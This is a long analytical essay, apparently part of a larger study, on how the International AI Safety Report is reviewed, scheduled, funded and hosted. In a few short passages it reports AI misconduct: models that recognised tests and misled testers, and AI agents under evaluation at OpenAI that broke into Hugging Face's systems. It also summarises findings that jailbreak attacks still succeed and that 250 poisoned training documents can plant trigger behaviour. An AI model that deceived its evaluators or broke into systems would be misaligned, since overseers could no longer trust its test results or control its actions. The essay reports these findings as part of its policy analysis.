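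Bengio and colleagues describe the 2026 review in three stages. First, outside specialists read early drafts. These were presumably the 71 informal reviewers, although the edition does not say so. The 71 include the economists David Autor and Anton Korinek, who would have been natural readers for the section on jobs, and Sander van der Linden, a psychologist who studies misinformation. At this stage, reviewers can still point out that a section misses an important study or has the wrong structure.

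Next, the team combined the sections into a full draft and sent it to the panel, the senior advisers and reviewers from industry and civil society. Reviewers can spot problems in a full draft that they would miss in a single section, such as two chapters that describe the same evidence differently, but by then large changes are harder to make.

Finally, the writing team and Bengio decided which comments to use. The edition gives no dates for any stage, so it is unclear how long reviewers had.

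The AI Forum New Zealand has published an unusual account of the 2025 review from a reviewer's side. It wrote that it was one of "only 80 organisations globally" to receive an invitation. Because the draft was confidential, it set up a special subcommittee to prepare its response. The subcommittee broadly supported the draft but asked for more attention to several subjects:

- the harm that biased algorithms and unrepresentative data can do to Māori and other indigenous peoples;
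- AI for languages with little training data;
- data governance, including privacy and intellectual property;
- what happens when AI is combined with other technologies, such as robotics.

If 80 organisations really were invited, fewer than half appear in the acknowledgements. The others may have declined, sent nothing or preferred not to be named. The response rate matters because a list of 33 reviewers does not show which kinds of organisation had the time and staff to comment.

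The label "civil society" is also used loosely. Most of the eight people on the AI Forum's subcommittee came from businesses, including the telecoms company Spark. The 2026 list of civil society reviewers includes NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry. The 2025 list included the Australian government's temporary AI expert group, which advised ministers. Counting the names under each heading therefore doesn't show how much of the outside review came from people independent of business and government.

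Five of the 30 civil society organisations on the 2026 list also employed a writer of the report: the Carnegie Endowment, the Centre for the Governance of AI, SaferAI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Alan Turing Institute. Their comments may have come from other staff, and some overlap is hard to avoid in such a small field, but review by a writer's colleagues is a weaker check than review by strangers.

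### AI companies as reviewers

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the 2026 edition, and so had a chance to comment on its assessment of what their own models can do and how well they manage the risks. The edition describes, for example, the safety frameworks that 12 companies published or updated in 2025, which set out how each company plans to manage the risks of more capable models.

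Asking AI companies to review a draft is useful because they can correct errors that outsiders often can't, such as a wrong date or a misunderstood test result. If the writers published a mistake about a model, the company could use it to discredit the rest of the chapter. The writers would also learn before publication which passages the companies were likely to dispute.

A company might use its review to press for milder wording where the evidence is ambiguous, as it often is with AI risks. A large company can also have specialists check every paragraph, while a small charity may have only one person with a few spare evenings. The writers don't have to accept any comments, but a long, well-informed set is likely to influence them somewhat, even if they try to treat all reviewers alike.

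OpenAI is missing from the 2025 list of company reviewers, although Bengio added a note on its o3 model to that edition. The Chinese developer Zhipu reviewed the 2025 edition but is not on the 2026 list, and neither are DeepSeek and Alibaba. The acknowledgements do not show whether these companies declined or were never invited. An edition checked mainly by American companies could contain more mistakes about Chinese models.

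On balance, it is better to have the companies check the draft than to leave them out, but the process would be easier to trust if readers could see what the companies asked for.

### What contributors disclose

The contributor pages list employers but not financial interests. They sometimes record a change of job. The interim report notes that Paul Christiano was a senior adviser before he joined the US AI Safety Institute, and the 2025 edition has a similar note about Olubayo Adekanmbi's move to EqualyzAI. The 2026 edition adds LawZero to Bengio's affiliations.

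These notes are useful, but they do not always show who funds the writers. Two of the 2026 writers, including lead writer Stephen Clare, are listed as "Independent", so readers cannot see who else pays them. Many others work at non-profits whose donors are not listed. The pages also leave out Mila's contract to recruit the experts.

The edition lists the informal reviewers without affiliations. James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, is on the same list as academics such as Autor, and a reader who did not recognise his name could not tell that he worked for one of the companies under review. Adding affiliations would be easy, since the edition already gives employers for everyone else.

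Bengio may have asked contributors to declare their interests privately and dealt with any conflicts himself. If he did, neither the declaration form nor his rules for handling conflicts seem to be public. Most contributors probably have nothing embarrassing to declare, and publishing a short statement from each of the 33 writers and 24 senior advisers would take little work. Disclosure is more complicated for the panel because governments choose its members, but the members could at least be asked for statements.

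### What outsiders can check

The IPCC publishes the comments on its drafts and the authors' replies, so anyone can look up what a government or an oil company wanted to change and why the authors agreed or refused. The IPCC's review editors also check that the authors have dealt properly with the comments.

The editions of the International AI Safety Report do not include the reviewers' comments or the replies to them, and no separate collection appears to be public. Bengio and colleagues do not say how many comments they received or what share they accepted, and they do not mention anyone outside the writing team who checked how the team handled the comments.

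Outsiders can check who wrote and reviewed an edition, look up its sources and compare it with earlier editions, but they cannot find out whether Meta objected to the section on open-weight models, or whether a sentence changed because of a new study or because of a complaint. They also cannot verify the UK government's assurance that the Chair and writers considered all the feedback on the 2025 edition.

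Even when a reviewer publishes its own account, readers cannot tell whether its comments changed the report. The AI Forum asked for attention to bias, privacy and intellectual property, and the 2025 edition has sections on all three, but so does the interim report, which came out before the AI Forum commented. The 2026 edition dropped those sections, although the AI Forum was again a reviewer. Nobody outside the project can tell whether the AI Forum objected or what reply it received.

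There are some arguments for keeping comments private. A government scientist may be franker if their minister will not read the comments in the press, and a company may point out an error more readily in private. Replying formally to every comment would also take time, and an annual report on AI has less time than the IPCC's assessments, which take years.

These reasons support a lighter system than the IPCC's, but they don't justify publishing nothing. The secretariat already collates the panel's comments. It could publish those from companies a few months after each edition, with brief replies to the important ones, and keep government officials' comments private. Readers have most reason to see the companies' comments because companies have the most obvious commercial interest in the text. A company that objected could decline to take part.

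### Corrections and criticism

There seems to be no public log of corrections to the Report. The UK government's page for the 2025 edition lists one update after publication, which added translations of the executive summary on 18 February 2025. Any later corrections would presumably appear on the Report's own website. Documents of this length probably contain some mistakes, so the lack of recorded corrections is not strong evidence that the review caught them all.

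It is also slightly less clear now where to report a mistake. The 2025 edition listed both the scientific lead and the secretariat as contacts for questions about its content. The post of scientific lead no longer exists, and the 2026 edition gives only the secretariat's address.

Published criticism of how Bengio appoints writers or handles comments on drafts is hard to find, as is any public reply from him. Ciarán Seoighe's dissent in the interim report concerned its tone and coverage, not the choice of authors or the review. The lack of criticism may mean that most people who know the process think it works well. But many of the people best placed to criticise it have written, advised on or reviewed an edition, and those who saw drafts in confidence may not feel free to say how their comments were handled.

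## Why did one report become annual editions with updates between them?

In February 2024, the UK government planned a single report in two versions. Under paragraph 12 of its rules, the first would come out in the second quarter of that year and a fuller one, building on it, in the fourth. The rules left open what would come next. Under paragraph 13, the secretariat was only to explore options for later reports and, if it could, announce a plan before the second version appeared.

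A second full report came out two years later, with two key updates in between. No single decision seems to have created this series. The UK agreed with its partners to carry on, and the publication dates depended mostly on the summits. Bengio's team added the updates because it thought a yearly report was too slow.

### An interim report for Seoul

The interim report came out on 17 May 2024, on schedule and a few days before the AI Seoul Summit. It was meant to give the governments meeting there something to discuss, and to attract criticism while there was still time to use it. Bengio called it "only the beginning of a journey" and promised to add evidence and scientific viewpoints in the final version. In its announcement, the UK government said that industry and civil society would now contribute evidence too. Both had played very little part in the interim report.

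Labelling the report "interim" was sensible because the team had about six months to review a whole field and could publish its work without claiming it was complete.

Some contributors already expected more than one further version. Bronwyn Fox, then Australia's panel member, was one of thirteen contributors quoted in the UK's announcement, and she looked forward to hearing more from First Nations peoples "in future reports".

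### Why the full report came out in January

The UK government gave two dates for the final version in that same announcement. It expected the report "by the end of 2024" and also in time for the AI Action Summit in France, which took place in February 2025. The UK published the report on 29 January 2025, four weeks after the end of 2024.

The change seems to have no official explanation. The writers finished on 5 December, so the drafting was not very late. The people running the project most likely saw little point in releasing a long report just before Christmas, since ministers would not meet until February.

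One benefit of the delay was that Bengio could still add his note about the o3 test results, which OpenAI released after the writers had stopped. If the report had come out in the first half of December, it would have been out of date within weeks.

The 2025 edition had 229 pages before the references, up from 90 in the interim report. It had a new section on open-weight models, and Bengio wrote in his foreword that contributors had also made every section more rigorous. They had reorganised the text for policymakers by pointing out gaps in the evidence and the main challenges for policy. The interim report had explained what researchers knew and disputed, and the 2025 edition made it easier for governments to see where missing knowledge would cause them problems.

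Each summit has given the report a deadline and an audience. A minister from the host country has written a foreword every time: Lee Jong-Ho of South Korea in 2024, Clara Chappaz of France in 2025 and Ashwini Vaishnaw of India in 2026. The drawback is that AI companies do not schedule their releases around the summits.

### The decision to continue

On the day it published the 2025 edition, the UK government announced that the project would continue. The announcement was in the notes to editors of its press release, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit* (2025). Bengio would remain Chair for 2025, and the UK would keep providing the secretariat for the time being. The hope in the rules was that the plan would come out before the second version of the report, but it came out at the same time, unless an earlier announcement left no public trace.

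The UK government listed the discussions that would inform the longer-term arrangements, including those on the UN's Global Digital Compact and in the network of national AI safety institutes. It did not promise a second report by any date, say that reports would be annual, or mention key updates.

On its web page for the 2025 edition, the UK government wrote that it had "agreed with participating countries" to carry on. It did not name the countries or explain how they had agreed, and no other government seems to have published its own account. The UK's wording deserves some caution, because in the press release it also wrongly described all 100 experts as "put forward by" governments. But France publicly supported continuing. Chappaz said in the press release that the work "must be perpetuated in the long term", and she and Peter Kyle, the UK's technology secretary, promised in their joint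 foreword to maintain its momentum.

According to Bengio and colleagues, planning for the 2026 edition started in February 2025, within about a month of the announcement. Bengio had already referred to "future publications" in his foreword to the 2025 edition. The people involved had probably decided to produce further editions some time before the UK told the public.

It is less clear when the Report became annual. By October 2025 Bengio was writing about "a single yearly publication" as though this were an established arrangement, but no public document seems to have established it. Only two full editions have come out so far, a year and five days apart. The Paris and New Delhi summits were both in February, so the publication dates don't show whether the Report follows the calendar or the summits. That will become clear only if a summit takes place at another time of year.

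### The argument for key updates

Bengio explained the new format in his foreword to the first key update, which the UK government published on 15 October 2025. He wrote that significant changes in AI can happen within months and sometimes weeks, so one publication a year cannot keep up. He and his lead writers made the same argument in an opinion piece for Transformer.

In July 2025, for example, several general-purpose AI models solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians. They did so under competition-like conditions, and their scores were high enough for a gold medal. The report's 2025 edition was then six months old, and the next was more than six months away. An official who relied only on the full editions would have spent half a year with an outdated picture of what AI could do in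 mathematics.

Officials had reason to care about AI's progress in mathematics. The October update explained that better mathematical reasoning also helps AI systems check safety-critical software, solve scientific problems and contribute to AI research. It attributed much of the recent progress to new training methods, which reward a model for correct answers and teach it to work through a problem in steps. In earlier years, most of the improvement had come from building larger models. A government that tracked AI progress mainly by model size would have needed to know about this change.

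With the key update, readers learned about the Olympiad after three months instead of six, which was a real improvement but still slower than the "weeks" in Bengio's foreword. Some of the update's figures were also slightly out of date when it was published. For example, it reported that the best models could answer about 26% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, but that figure was from August.

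Part of the delay comes from work that a news report would not include. The report noted that the best models could solve over 60% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software engineering tasks, up from about 40% in late 2024, but warned that some models seemed to have memorised parts of the test. One analysis found that up to 35% of the models' text matched the benchmark word for word, compared with 18% for similar tasks from other benchmarks. Readers who saw only the score would have overestimated the models.

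### What the two updates cover

The first key update has two parts, one on advances in capabilities and one on what they mean for several areas of risk, including biological weapons, cyberattacks, jobs and human oversight of AI systems. For instance, it reports that a small number of studies found models recognising that they were being tested and misleading the testers. It adds that this evidence comes mainly from laboratories and that its meaning for the real world is very uncertain.

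The UK government published the second update on 25 November 2025. It covers what people are doing about the risks through technical safeguards, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or monitoring what it produces, and through company policies and government rules. It reports that attacks using specially written inputs to get around a model's safeguards had become less successful, but that a skilled attacker with ten attempts still succeeded about half the time. It also reports that as few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data could be enough to make it misbehave in response to particular prompts.

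Both updates are much narrower than a full edition. Each has two main parts, while the 2026 edition has three chapters divided into 16 sections. The November update mentions measures to make society more resilient only in passing and defers them to the 2026 edition.

Everyone who wrote the two updates also worked on the 2026 edition, so the updates were partly previews of it. The Olympiad results, the extra safeguards against biological misuse and the 12 companies with safety frameworks all reappear in the 2026 edition. The word "necessarily" in its disclaimer had also appeared in the November update.

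This was an efficient way to work, but it made the updates less effective at solving the timing problem. Both came out in the last four months before the 2026 edition. The 2025 edition, published in January, had been growing out of date for eight and a half months before the first update. An update in May or June would have been more useful than a second one in November, although the new lead writers may not have been ready that early.

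Readers comparing an update with a full edition also need to check how each figure is defined. The October update reported that AI systems could complete software tasks that take a person over two hours, up from 18 minutes a year earlier. In February the comparable figure was only about half an hour. It was lower because the measure had changed, not because AI had got worse. The October figure was for tasks that the systems completed half the time, while the February figure was for tasks they could complete "reliably", which presumably means a higher success rate. The October measure is useful for judging what AI might be able to do, and the February measure for deciding whether to depend on it.

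### A lighter review

The contributor pages and acknowledgements show how much smaller the operation was for the updates:

| | First key update | Second key update | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing team | 18 | 13 | 33 |
| Senior advisers | 23 | 23 | 24 |
| Panel | "Technical feedback only" | "Technical feedback only" | "Technical feedback only" |
| Outside organisations named as reviewers | 0 | 0 | 48 |
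| Individuals thanked for comments | 5 | 3 | 71 |

The headcounts for the updates' writing teams include Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann, who had been the project's interim leads earlier in 2025.

The panel gave feedback on both updates, but it is unclear how. The 2024 rules require at least two meetings during the development of each "Report" but do not mention key updates, and neither update describes its review. The updates came out less than six weeks apart, while the same people were preparing a full edition, so it seems unlikely that the panel held two separate meetings for each, and members probably sent written comments.

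Neither update names an AI company or a civil society organisation as a reviewer. The Australian government's page about the November update lists four Australian organisations as contributors, including the Gradient Institute and Harmony Intelligence, but none of the four is in the update's own acknowledgements. All four reviewed the 2026 edition, and the government's page about that edition has the same list, so the government may have used one list for both pages. It is also possible that outside organisations read the update and the secretariat did not name them.

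If the companies did not see the drafts, they could not press for milder wording, but they also could not correct mistakes about their own safeguards, which take up much of the second update. The eight specialists thanked for comments, all of whom also informally reviewed the 2026 edition, could not check as much as 48 organisations.

Still, it was reasonable to accept a lighter review in order to publish quickly. A full consultation would have delayed both updates by weeks or months, leaving little reason to publish them separately. The material that went into the 2026 edition also had a second, more thorough review there. But readers should know which kind of review a publication has had, and a sentence or two at the front of each update would have been enough to tell them.

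### How the format changed in 2026

The 2026 edition is about a third shorter than the previous one, presumably largely because its scope is narrower. It has 156 pages before the references and, according to Transformer, 220 with them.

Bengio and colleagues cut the executive summary even more, from ten pages in 2025 to three in 2026. The 2025 summary also came after two pages of key findings. For 2026 there is also an extended summary for policymakers, presumably for officials who want more than three pages but will not read 150. Two summaries are better than a single one of ten pages, because a minister needs something shorter and the adviser who has to brief them needs more detail.

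A new page near the front lists seven key developments since the 2025 edition. One is that testing AI systems before release has become harder, partly because models more often distinguish tests from real use. The interim report and the 2025 edition had no equivalent page, although Bengio described the main changes in his 2025 foreword. Such a list is useful only in a report that comes out repeatedly, because it tells readers of the previous edition what has changed.

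The biggest change in method is how the reports treat the future. The interim report recorded the experts' disagreement about the pace of progress, which was of little use to officials.

For 2026, Bengio and colleagues used research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to offer scenarios and forecasts. A scenario describes one way in which events could develop, while a forecast estimates how likely something is or when it will happen. The section on future capabilities, which had covered "coming years" in 2025, now has an end date of 2030. In the executive summary, the writers consider three possibilities plausible for that period:

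- Progress slows or stops, for example because developers run short of data or energy.
- It continues at the current rate.
- It accelerates dramatically, perhaps because AI systems begin to speed up AI research.

These possibilities are so different that they rule out very little, and the report does not claim otherwise. But it names possible causes of a slowdown and of an acceleration that governments can watch for. For example, a slowdown would become more likely if data centres could no longer get enough electricity. Officials can plan for such a shortage more easily than for a disagreement among experts.

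Forecasts have another advantage in a series, because later writers can check them. If forecasters expected a certain result by 2027 and it arrived in 2026, the next edition could report the error and readers could adjust their trust. This works only if the writers go back to old forecasts, including those that proved wrong, and the rules do not require them to.

### After February 2026

A search in early October found no key update or further edition published after 3 February 2026, and no announcement of one. In the 2026 edition, neither Bengio's foreword nor the "About this Report" page mentions a third report or more key updates. The UK government has not given any dates for future reports.

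The updates may not have ended. In 2025 the first one came out 259 days after the full edition, and by 7 October 2026 only 246 days had passed since the latest edition. If the team keeps to the same schedule, an update could appear within weeks. Until then, given Bengio's own reasoning about the speed of the field, readers of the 2026 edition have reason to assume that its account of what AI can do is already well out of date.

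## Who runs the report, who pays for it, and how long will that last?

The UK government runs the Report, mainly through a secretariat in the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the published contracts show only British funding. In January 2025 the government promised to keep providing the secretariat until the Report had a permanent home. Nobody appears to have announced one by early October 2026, and the contract covering the 2026 edition's writers was due to end in March.

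### What the secretariat does

Under paragraphs 26 to 30 of the UK government's 2024 rules, the secretariat handles all the administration and must deliver the Report on time and to a high standard. It manages the recruitment of writers, leads in forming the panel and convenes its meetings. It should also meet the Chair regularly and advise him on all his duties.

Some of the secretariat's work affects the text more directly. It collates the panel's comments and coordinates the edits that follow (paragraph 28), and it advises the Chair on making the Report suitable for policymakers (paragraph 30).

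Collating comments requires judgement. Suppose eleven panel members comment on a paragraph about cyberattacks. Six find it too alarming, four want it shorter, and one has noticed a wrong figure. If staff passed on all eleven comments word for word, the Chair would probably correct the figure, but if they wrote that "most members find the paragraph too alarming", the Chair might never hear about the error. The rules do not specify a method. Some summarising is hard to avoid with 32 members and 150 pages, and there is no public sign that the staff have done it badly.

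Advice on the audience is useful because researchers often don't notice which terms a minister won't know. But an edit for clarity can change the emphasis, for example by moving a caveat from the first sentence of a paragraph to the last. The Chair can refuse such an edit if he notices the shift in emphasis.

### London and Montreal

The rules describe a single secretariat, but it has two teams, one at AISI and one at Mila. In the second key update, the UK government named eight staff at AISI and five at Mila, and AISI had nine by the 2026 edition. Announcements tend to mention only AISI. For example, the November 2025 press release, which AAP carried, places the secretariat there, although it gives press contacts at both Mila and DSIT.

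No public document seems to set out who does what, but a procurement notice from April 2025 gives a fair idea. In it, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology said that AISI needed an outside organisation to find, employ and pay the people who would produce the 2026 edition, including writers, copy-editors, proofreaders and graphic designers. Mila, a research institute in Montreal, got the job. AISI presumably deals with the panel, since a ministry in Kenya or Saudi Arabia would expect to hear from another government rather than a research institute.

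Under this arrangement, Mila does much of the recruitment work that paragraph 27 gives to the secretariat. DSIT's reason was that the writers had to be accountable to Bengio, and that employing them through "Yoshua's organisation" linked them directly to him. This is a good argument, because a writer with a contract from Mila has less reason to worry about what British ministers think than one on the government's payroll.

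DSIT's argument for awarding Mila the contract without a competition is weaker now than when DSIT made it. In January 2025, Mila listed Bengio as its founder and scientific director. By February 2026, he was only Mila's scientific adviser, according to the report's Office of the Chair. DSIT's successors would need a better reason to award Mila another contract this way.

### AISI changes departments

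In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT, which had included AISI, and divided its work among other departments. Responsibility for AISI moves to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the work of government, according to the UK government fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*, first published on 22 July. Civil Service World's *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet* reports the same move. A June 2026 version of AISI's website, which describes AISI as part of DSIT, is therefore out of date.

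The fact sheet does not mention the Report. The AISI staff presumably took the work with them, but DSIT, which had housed them, also signed the contracts. Its minister extended Bengio's appointment, and the publication number of the 2026 edition is "DSIT 2026/001". The Cabinet Office has probably taken over most of these responsibilities, though the government has not explained this publicly.

The move brings the secretariat closer to the prime minister, which could win the Report more attention in London. It also puts the secretariat in the department responsible for the government's AI strategy, whose aims include economic growth, so the department might find a gloomy report inconvenient. But DSIT had the same conflict, since it had to promote the AI industry while its staff organised a review of the industry's risks.

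### What the contracts show

Three British contracts for the Report are public:

| Date of contract or award | Supplier | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 August 2024 | Mila | £200,000 | Interim report and 2025 edition |
| 19 May 2025 | Mila | £720,000 | Writers and production staff for the 2026 edition |
| 11 September 2025 | Acolad UK | Up to £62,820 | Translation of the 2026 edition |

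Together the contracts are worth up to £982,820. The dates and amounts come from notices by the UK government for the first contract, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology for the second, and DSIT (2025) for the translations.

The Report must have cost more than that, because the figure leaves out the wages of AISI's own staff. Nine full-time civil servants could easily cost several hundred thousand pounds a year, though the contributor list does not show how many of the nine worked on the Report full time. The £720,000 covers "other personnel", but it is unclear whether they include the five staff in Montreal. The notices give no figures for panel meetings, any fee to Bengio, or the total cost of any edition.

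If the whole £720,000 had gone to the 33 writers of the 2026 edition, each would have received just under £22,000 on average. Most of them probably got much less, since the money also had to pay for design and editing, and the lead writers must have worked far longer than someone who contributed to one section.

The second Mila contract is worth 3.6 times as much as the first, but the cost of the Report may not have risen that much. The government concluded the first contract in August 2024, three months after the release of the interim report, which the contract also covers. Mila had been advertising paid work for writers since February, so someone must have expected to pay them well before August. Perhaps DSIT and Mila completed the paperwork late, or another source of money covered the early months.

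DSIT held no competition for either contract with Mila. In 2024 the government explained only that, for technical reasons, nobody else could supply the service. The April 2025 notice gives much more detail and records that DSIT had prepared a conflicts assessment, in which a public buyer considers whether anyone involved has a private interest in the result. The notice does not include the assessment, which would be worth reading because Bengio's institute received the money and Bengio chose the writers it would pay.

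The notices show no money from Canada, other governments or charitable donors, but this is weak evidence that there was none, because British procurement notices would not normally record other funders' contributions. Rebecca Finlay, who runs the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, describes the Report as "UK-funded" (Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*). However, other countries contribute their nominees' time, which somebody has to pay for. The available evidence therefore supports calling the UK the main funder, but not the sole one.

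### One government, six roles

The UK has a larger part in the Report than any other government:

| Role | What the UK does |
|---|---|
| Commissioner | Chose Bengio as Chair and extended his appointment |
| Author of the rules | Issued the principles and procedures of February 2024 |
| Host | Employs most of the secretariat |
| Main known funder | Pays for the writers, the translations and its own staff |
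| Copyright owner | Owns the text through the Crown |
| Panel member | Nominates one person, like every other participating country |

Other governments have a seat on the panel and, if they are hosting the next summit, usually a foreword.

Accounts differ on whether the UK set the report's procedures alone. In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues write that the UK established them "unilaterally". On its page for the 2025 edition, the UK government describes them as "agreed by the Chair and Expert Advisory Panel". Both could be right if officials drafted the procedures and the panel then accepted them.

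Paragraph 21 of the rules gave the Crown copyright in only the interim report and the 2025 edition, but the second key update is also marked "© Crown owned 2025", so the UK kept the arrangement going. Copyright lets the UK control how others reuse the text but gives it no say over what the writers conclude. It could matter in practice if the Report moves, because a new host would need a licence from the UK to reuse old passages and charts.

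### Was there really no government influence?

Companies commented on drafts of the 2025 edition, so the UK government went too far in claiming that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". The rules give better support to the part of the claim about governments.

It would be hard for an official to order a change to the text, because the Chair decides the wording and chooses the writers, while the secretariat can only advise him. The ban on policy recommendations also gives governments less reason to interfere, and payment through Mila puts some distance between British officials and the writers. There is no public record of anyone trying to order a change.

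But a government can influence a report without ordering changes, and the rules leave several ways open.

The most important decision about who runs the report is the appointment of the Chair. In its April 2025 notice, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology described Bengio as a "direct Ministerial Appointment". In British practice, this means that a minister can choose someone without the open competition that is normal for the chairs of public bodies. Bengio was first appointed for 2024/2025, and the minister agreed to another 12 months so that he could deliver the 2026 edition. The rules protect the Chair from being overruled, but a minister can still decide not to renew his appointment.

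Bengio is probably hard to pressure in this way. He has a professorship and other work, and the UK needs his reputation more than he needs the post. A less famous successor with the same yearly appointment would have more reason to please the minister. A Chair appointed by more than one government for a fixed term of several years would be better protected.

The Report is similarly dependent on its funding. The £720,000 contract covered only one edition, so a government that disliked the Report could decline to fund the next edition without interfering with the text.

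The secretariat also gives the UK an advantage over other countries on the panel. British civil servants receive the comments from every government's nominee and coordinate the edits. In July 2025 the UK's own nominee worked in the same department as those civil servants, while the nominees of Kenya and Brazil, for example, had no colleagues among them. The UK's nominee could easily have found out what other countries had objected to, though nobody has suggested that he did.

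AISI also has interests of its own. It tests leading AI systems before their release, works with the companies that build them and has more than £15 million in grants for research. When the Report assesses how well such testing works, it is partly assessing the work of the organisation that runs its secretariat. In May 2024 AISI listed the interim report as "Product 3" in an account of its own work, after Inspect, its software for testing AI models. The label probably reflected pride in the work, but it is odd for a report whose authors are supposed to be independent of government.

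The change of scope in 2026 shows how hard it would be to detect influence of this kind. In February 2025, when planning for the 2026 edition began, the government renamed the AI Safety Institute and gave it a stronger focus on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. The 2026 edition kept its material on all of these and dropped its sections on bias, privacy and copyright. Officials could have encouraged this without giving an instruction. But Bengio gave his own reasons for the change, and the edition also has sections on jobs and human autonomy, which have little to do with security. Two groups that work together may simply have reached similar views about what was urgent.

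### The promise of a long-term home

On its page for the 2025 edition, the UK government promised to provide the secretariat until the Report had "a suitable long-term international home".

This commitment has no end date, which makes it more open-ended than anything the UK had offered before, and the secretariat stays where it is by default. But the government did not define "suitable", set a deadline or explain who had to agree on the new home. It promised only a secretariat, so the writers' pay and the Chair's appointment still depend on separate decisions.

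A promise like this may also delay the move it is meant to prepare for. As long as the UK supplies the staff and pays the writers, no other government has to fund the report or persuade an international organisation to take it on.

The UK has since withdrawn the page, with a note that the Report has moved to its own website. This looks like routine website maintenance, not a sign that the government abandoned its promise, and the government paid for another edition after making the promise. It is less clear how the government that took office in 2026 views its predecessor's promise, especially since it has broken up the department responsible for the Report.

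### Where could it go?

The fullest public discussion of a new host for the report is still an August 2024 paper by Pouget and colleagues. It grew out of a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment held with Oxford University's AI governance initiative. Its 24 authors, including Kwan Yee Ng and Scott Singer, both writers of the 2026 edition, wanted the annual report on advanced AI to have a permanent host, long-term funding and participants from more countries.

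Pouget and colleagues judged three possible hosts on four criteria. A competent host has the necessary money, contacts and expertise. An independent host draws on many governments and companies without being captured by any of them. With a robust host, disputes among its members or funders would not distort the work. With an inclusive host, a broad range of countries would take part, including those that build the most advanced AI.

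| Possible host | Competent | Independent | Robust | Globally inclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

They called these ratings initial and relative, so the table should not settle the question alone, and the reasons behind the ratings are more useful.

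**The network of AI safety institutes** links government bodies similar to AISI. Its members know the newest systems well, have close contacts with AI companies, and could share the cost. In 2024, though, only ten countries and the EU belonged to it, fewer than had supported the Report at Bletchley Park. These countries were mostly wealthy and on friendly terms with one another, and China was not among them. The institutes were also new and differed a good deal in size and purpose. Some might have had to take staff away from other work.

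**The OECD** has long published yearly expert reports, such as its *Economic Outlook*, and had already developed influential principles for AI. It had also absorbed the Global Partnership on AI, which has a wider membership. But the OECD has only 38 members, most of them rich and Western-aligned, and China is again not among them. It generally works by consensus, which makes it vulnerable to political disputes.

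**The International Science Council** is a non-governmental organisation of scientific bodies from around the world. It would be the most independent of the three. Its weakness is funding, which it tends to raise one project at a time. It might also have more difficulty than a government body in getting information from AI companies.

Pouget and colleagues use Antarctic research as an example of how the council could work. Countries fund the Scientific Committee on Antarctic Research and send delegates who set its main direction, while scientists do the research. The drawback is that governments may be slow to act on the results. Negotiations over protected areas in the Southern Ocean, for example, had been going on since 2002.

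They advised against the UN as host, partly because they thought AISI's knowledgeable staff helped the Report greatly and would be hard for the UN to replace. They wanted the UN to publish its own, broader assessment every few years, with governments closely involved in the drafting. But if the world could have only one process, they thought a scientific report led by the UN would probably be the most viable.

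The UK, which is not in the table, compares rather well on country participation. China has had a member on the Report's panel from the start, as have India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia. If the Report moved to the OECD or the network of institutes, it would gain an international host but might lose China, leaving readers with views from fewer of the countries that matter most.

### What has been decided since 2024

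No decision about a permanent home appears to be public, though each of the candidates looks a little different now.

The OECD has become more involved in the Report by nominating a panel member and contributing to the scenarios in the 2026 edition. But the United States, an OECD member, was not on the panel that year. The OECD works by consensus, so it probably could not take over the Report if the US government objected.

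The network has a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which AISI was using by February 2026. The name suggests an interest in how to test AI systems, which would be a rather different job from reviewing everything known about AI risks each year. The International Science Council does not seem to have made a public offer.

Pouget and colleagues also recommended keeping the UK process going as a temporary measure until something else was ready. This is the only part of their advice on the Report's future that the UK has clearly followed.

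The present arrangement may still be the best option for a few more years. Its main weakness is that it depends on one government's yearly decisions. The countries involved could reduce that dependence without moving the Report. Canada or France, for example, could pay part of the bill or second staff to the secretariat. A report commissioned by Britain can still have influence abroad. Pouget and colleagues point to the Stern Review, a 2006 study of the economics of climate change that the UK government ordered and the UN later used in its own work.

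### A second panel with the same scientist in charge

The UN General Assembly created its own body, the UN Scientific Panel, in August 2025, and Bengio now co-chairs it. The panel consists of independent experts and looks more like the Report than like the slow, government-led process that Pouget and colleagues had recommended in the Carnegie paper.

The UN panel's work came to resemble the Report more closely during 2026. According to Xinhua, the panel raised the Report's "evidence dilemma" under another name in its preliminary report in July. In September, the panel published its first thematic brief, its equivalent of the Report's key updates.

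The brief also covers loss of control over AI, one of the Report's central subjects. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release of 21 September, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief examines how AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. The panel concluded that stopping this incident did not show that people could reliably keep AI agents under control.

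The two series define loss of control differently. In the brief, it means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The Report's 2025 edition uses a narrower definition, which adds that there is no clear way to regain control. The Hugging Face incident is closer to the brief's definition than to the Report's, because people did stop it.

Bengio narrowed the Report partly to complement the UN's work, and this overlap weakens that reason. If the UN panel can publish on loss of control within months of an incident, governments may ask why they need a second review of the same risks.

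The UN panel's preliminary report covered seven areas, from agriculture to child safety, so the panel's 40 experts cannot give all their attention to advanced AI. The Report had 33 writers in 2026 for a much narrower subject. A detailed annual report could supply evidence to the UN panel, which would then not have to do all the technical work itself.

Pouget and colleagues suggested a written agreement for this purpose, in which the UN would formally request the annual report and explain how it would use the findings. No such agreement appears to be public. In July 2026 Finlay wrote that the Report and similar efforts had been "largely moving in isolation". She wanted the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance to help connect them. This meeting of governments and others first took place that month.

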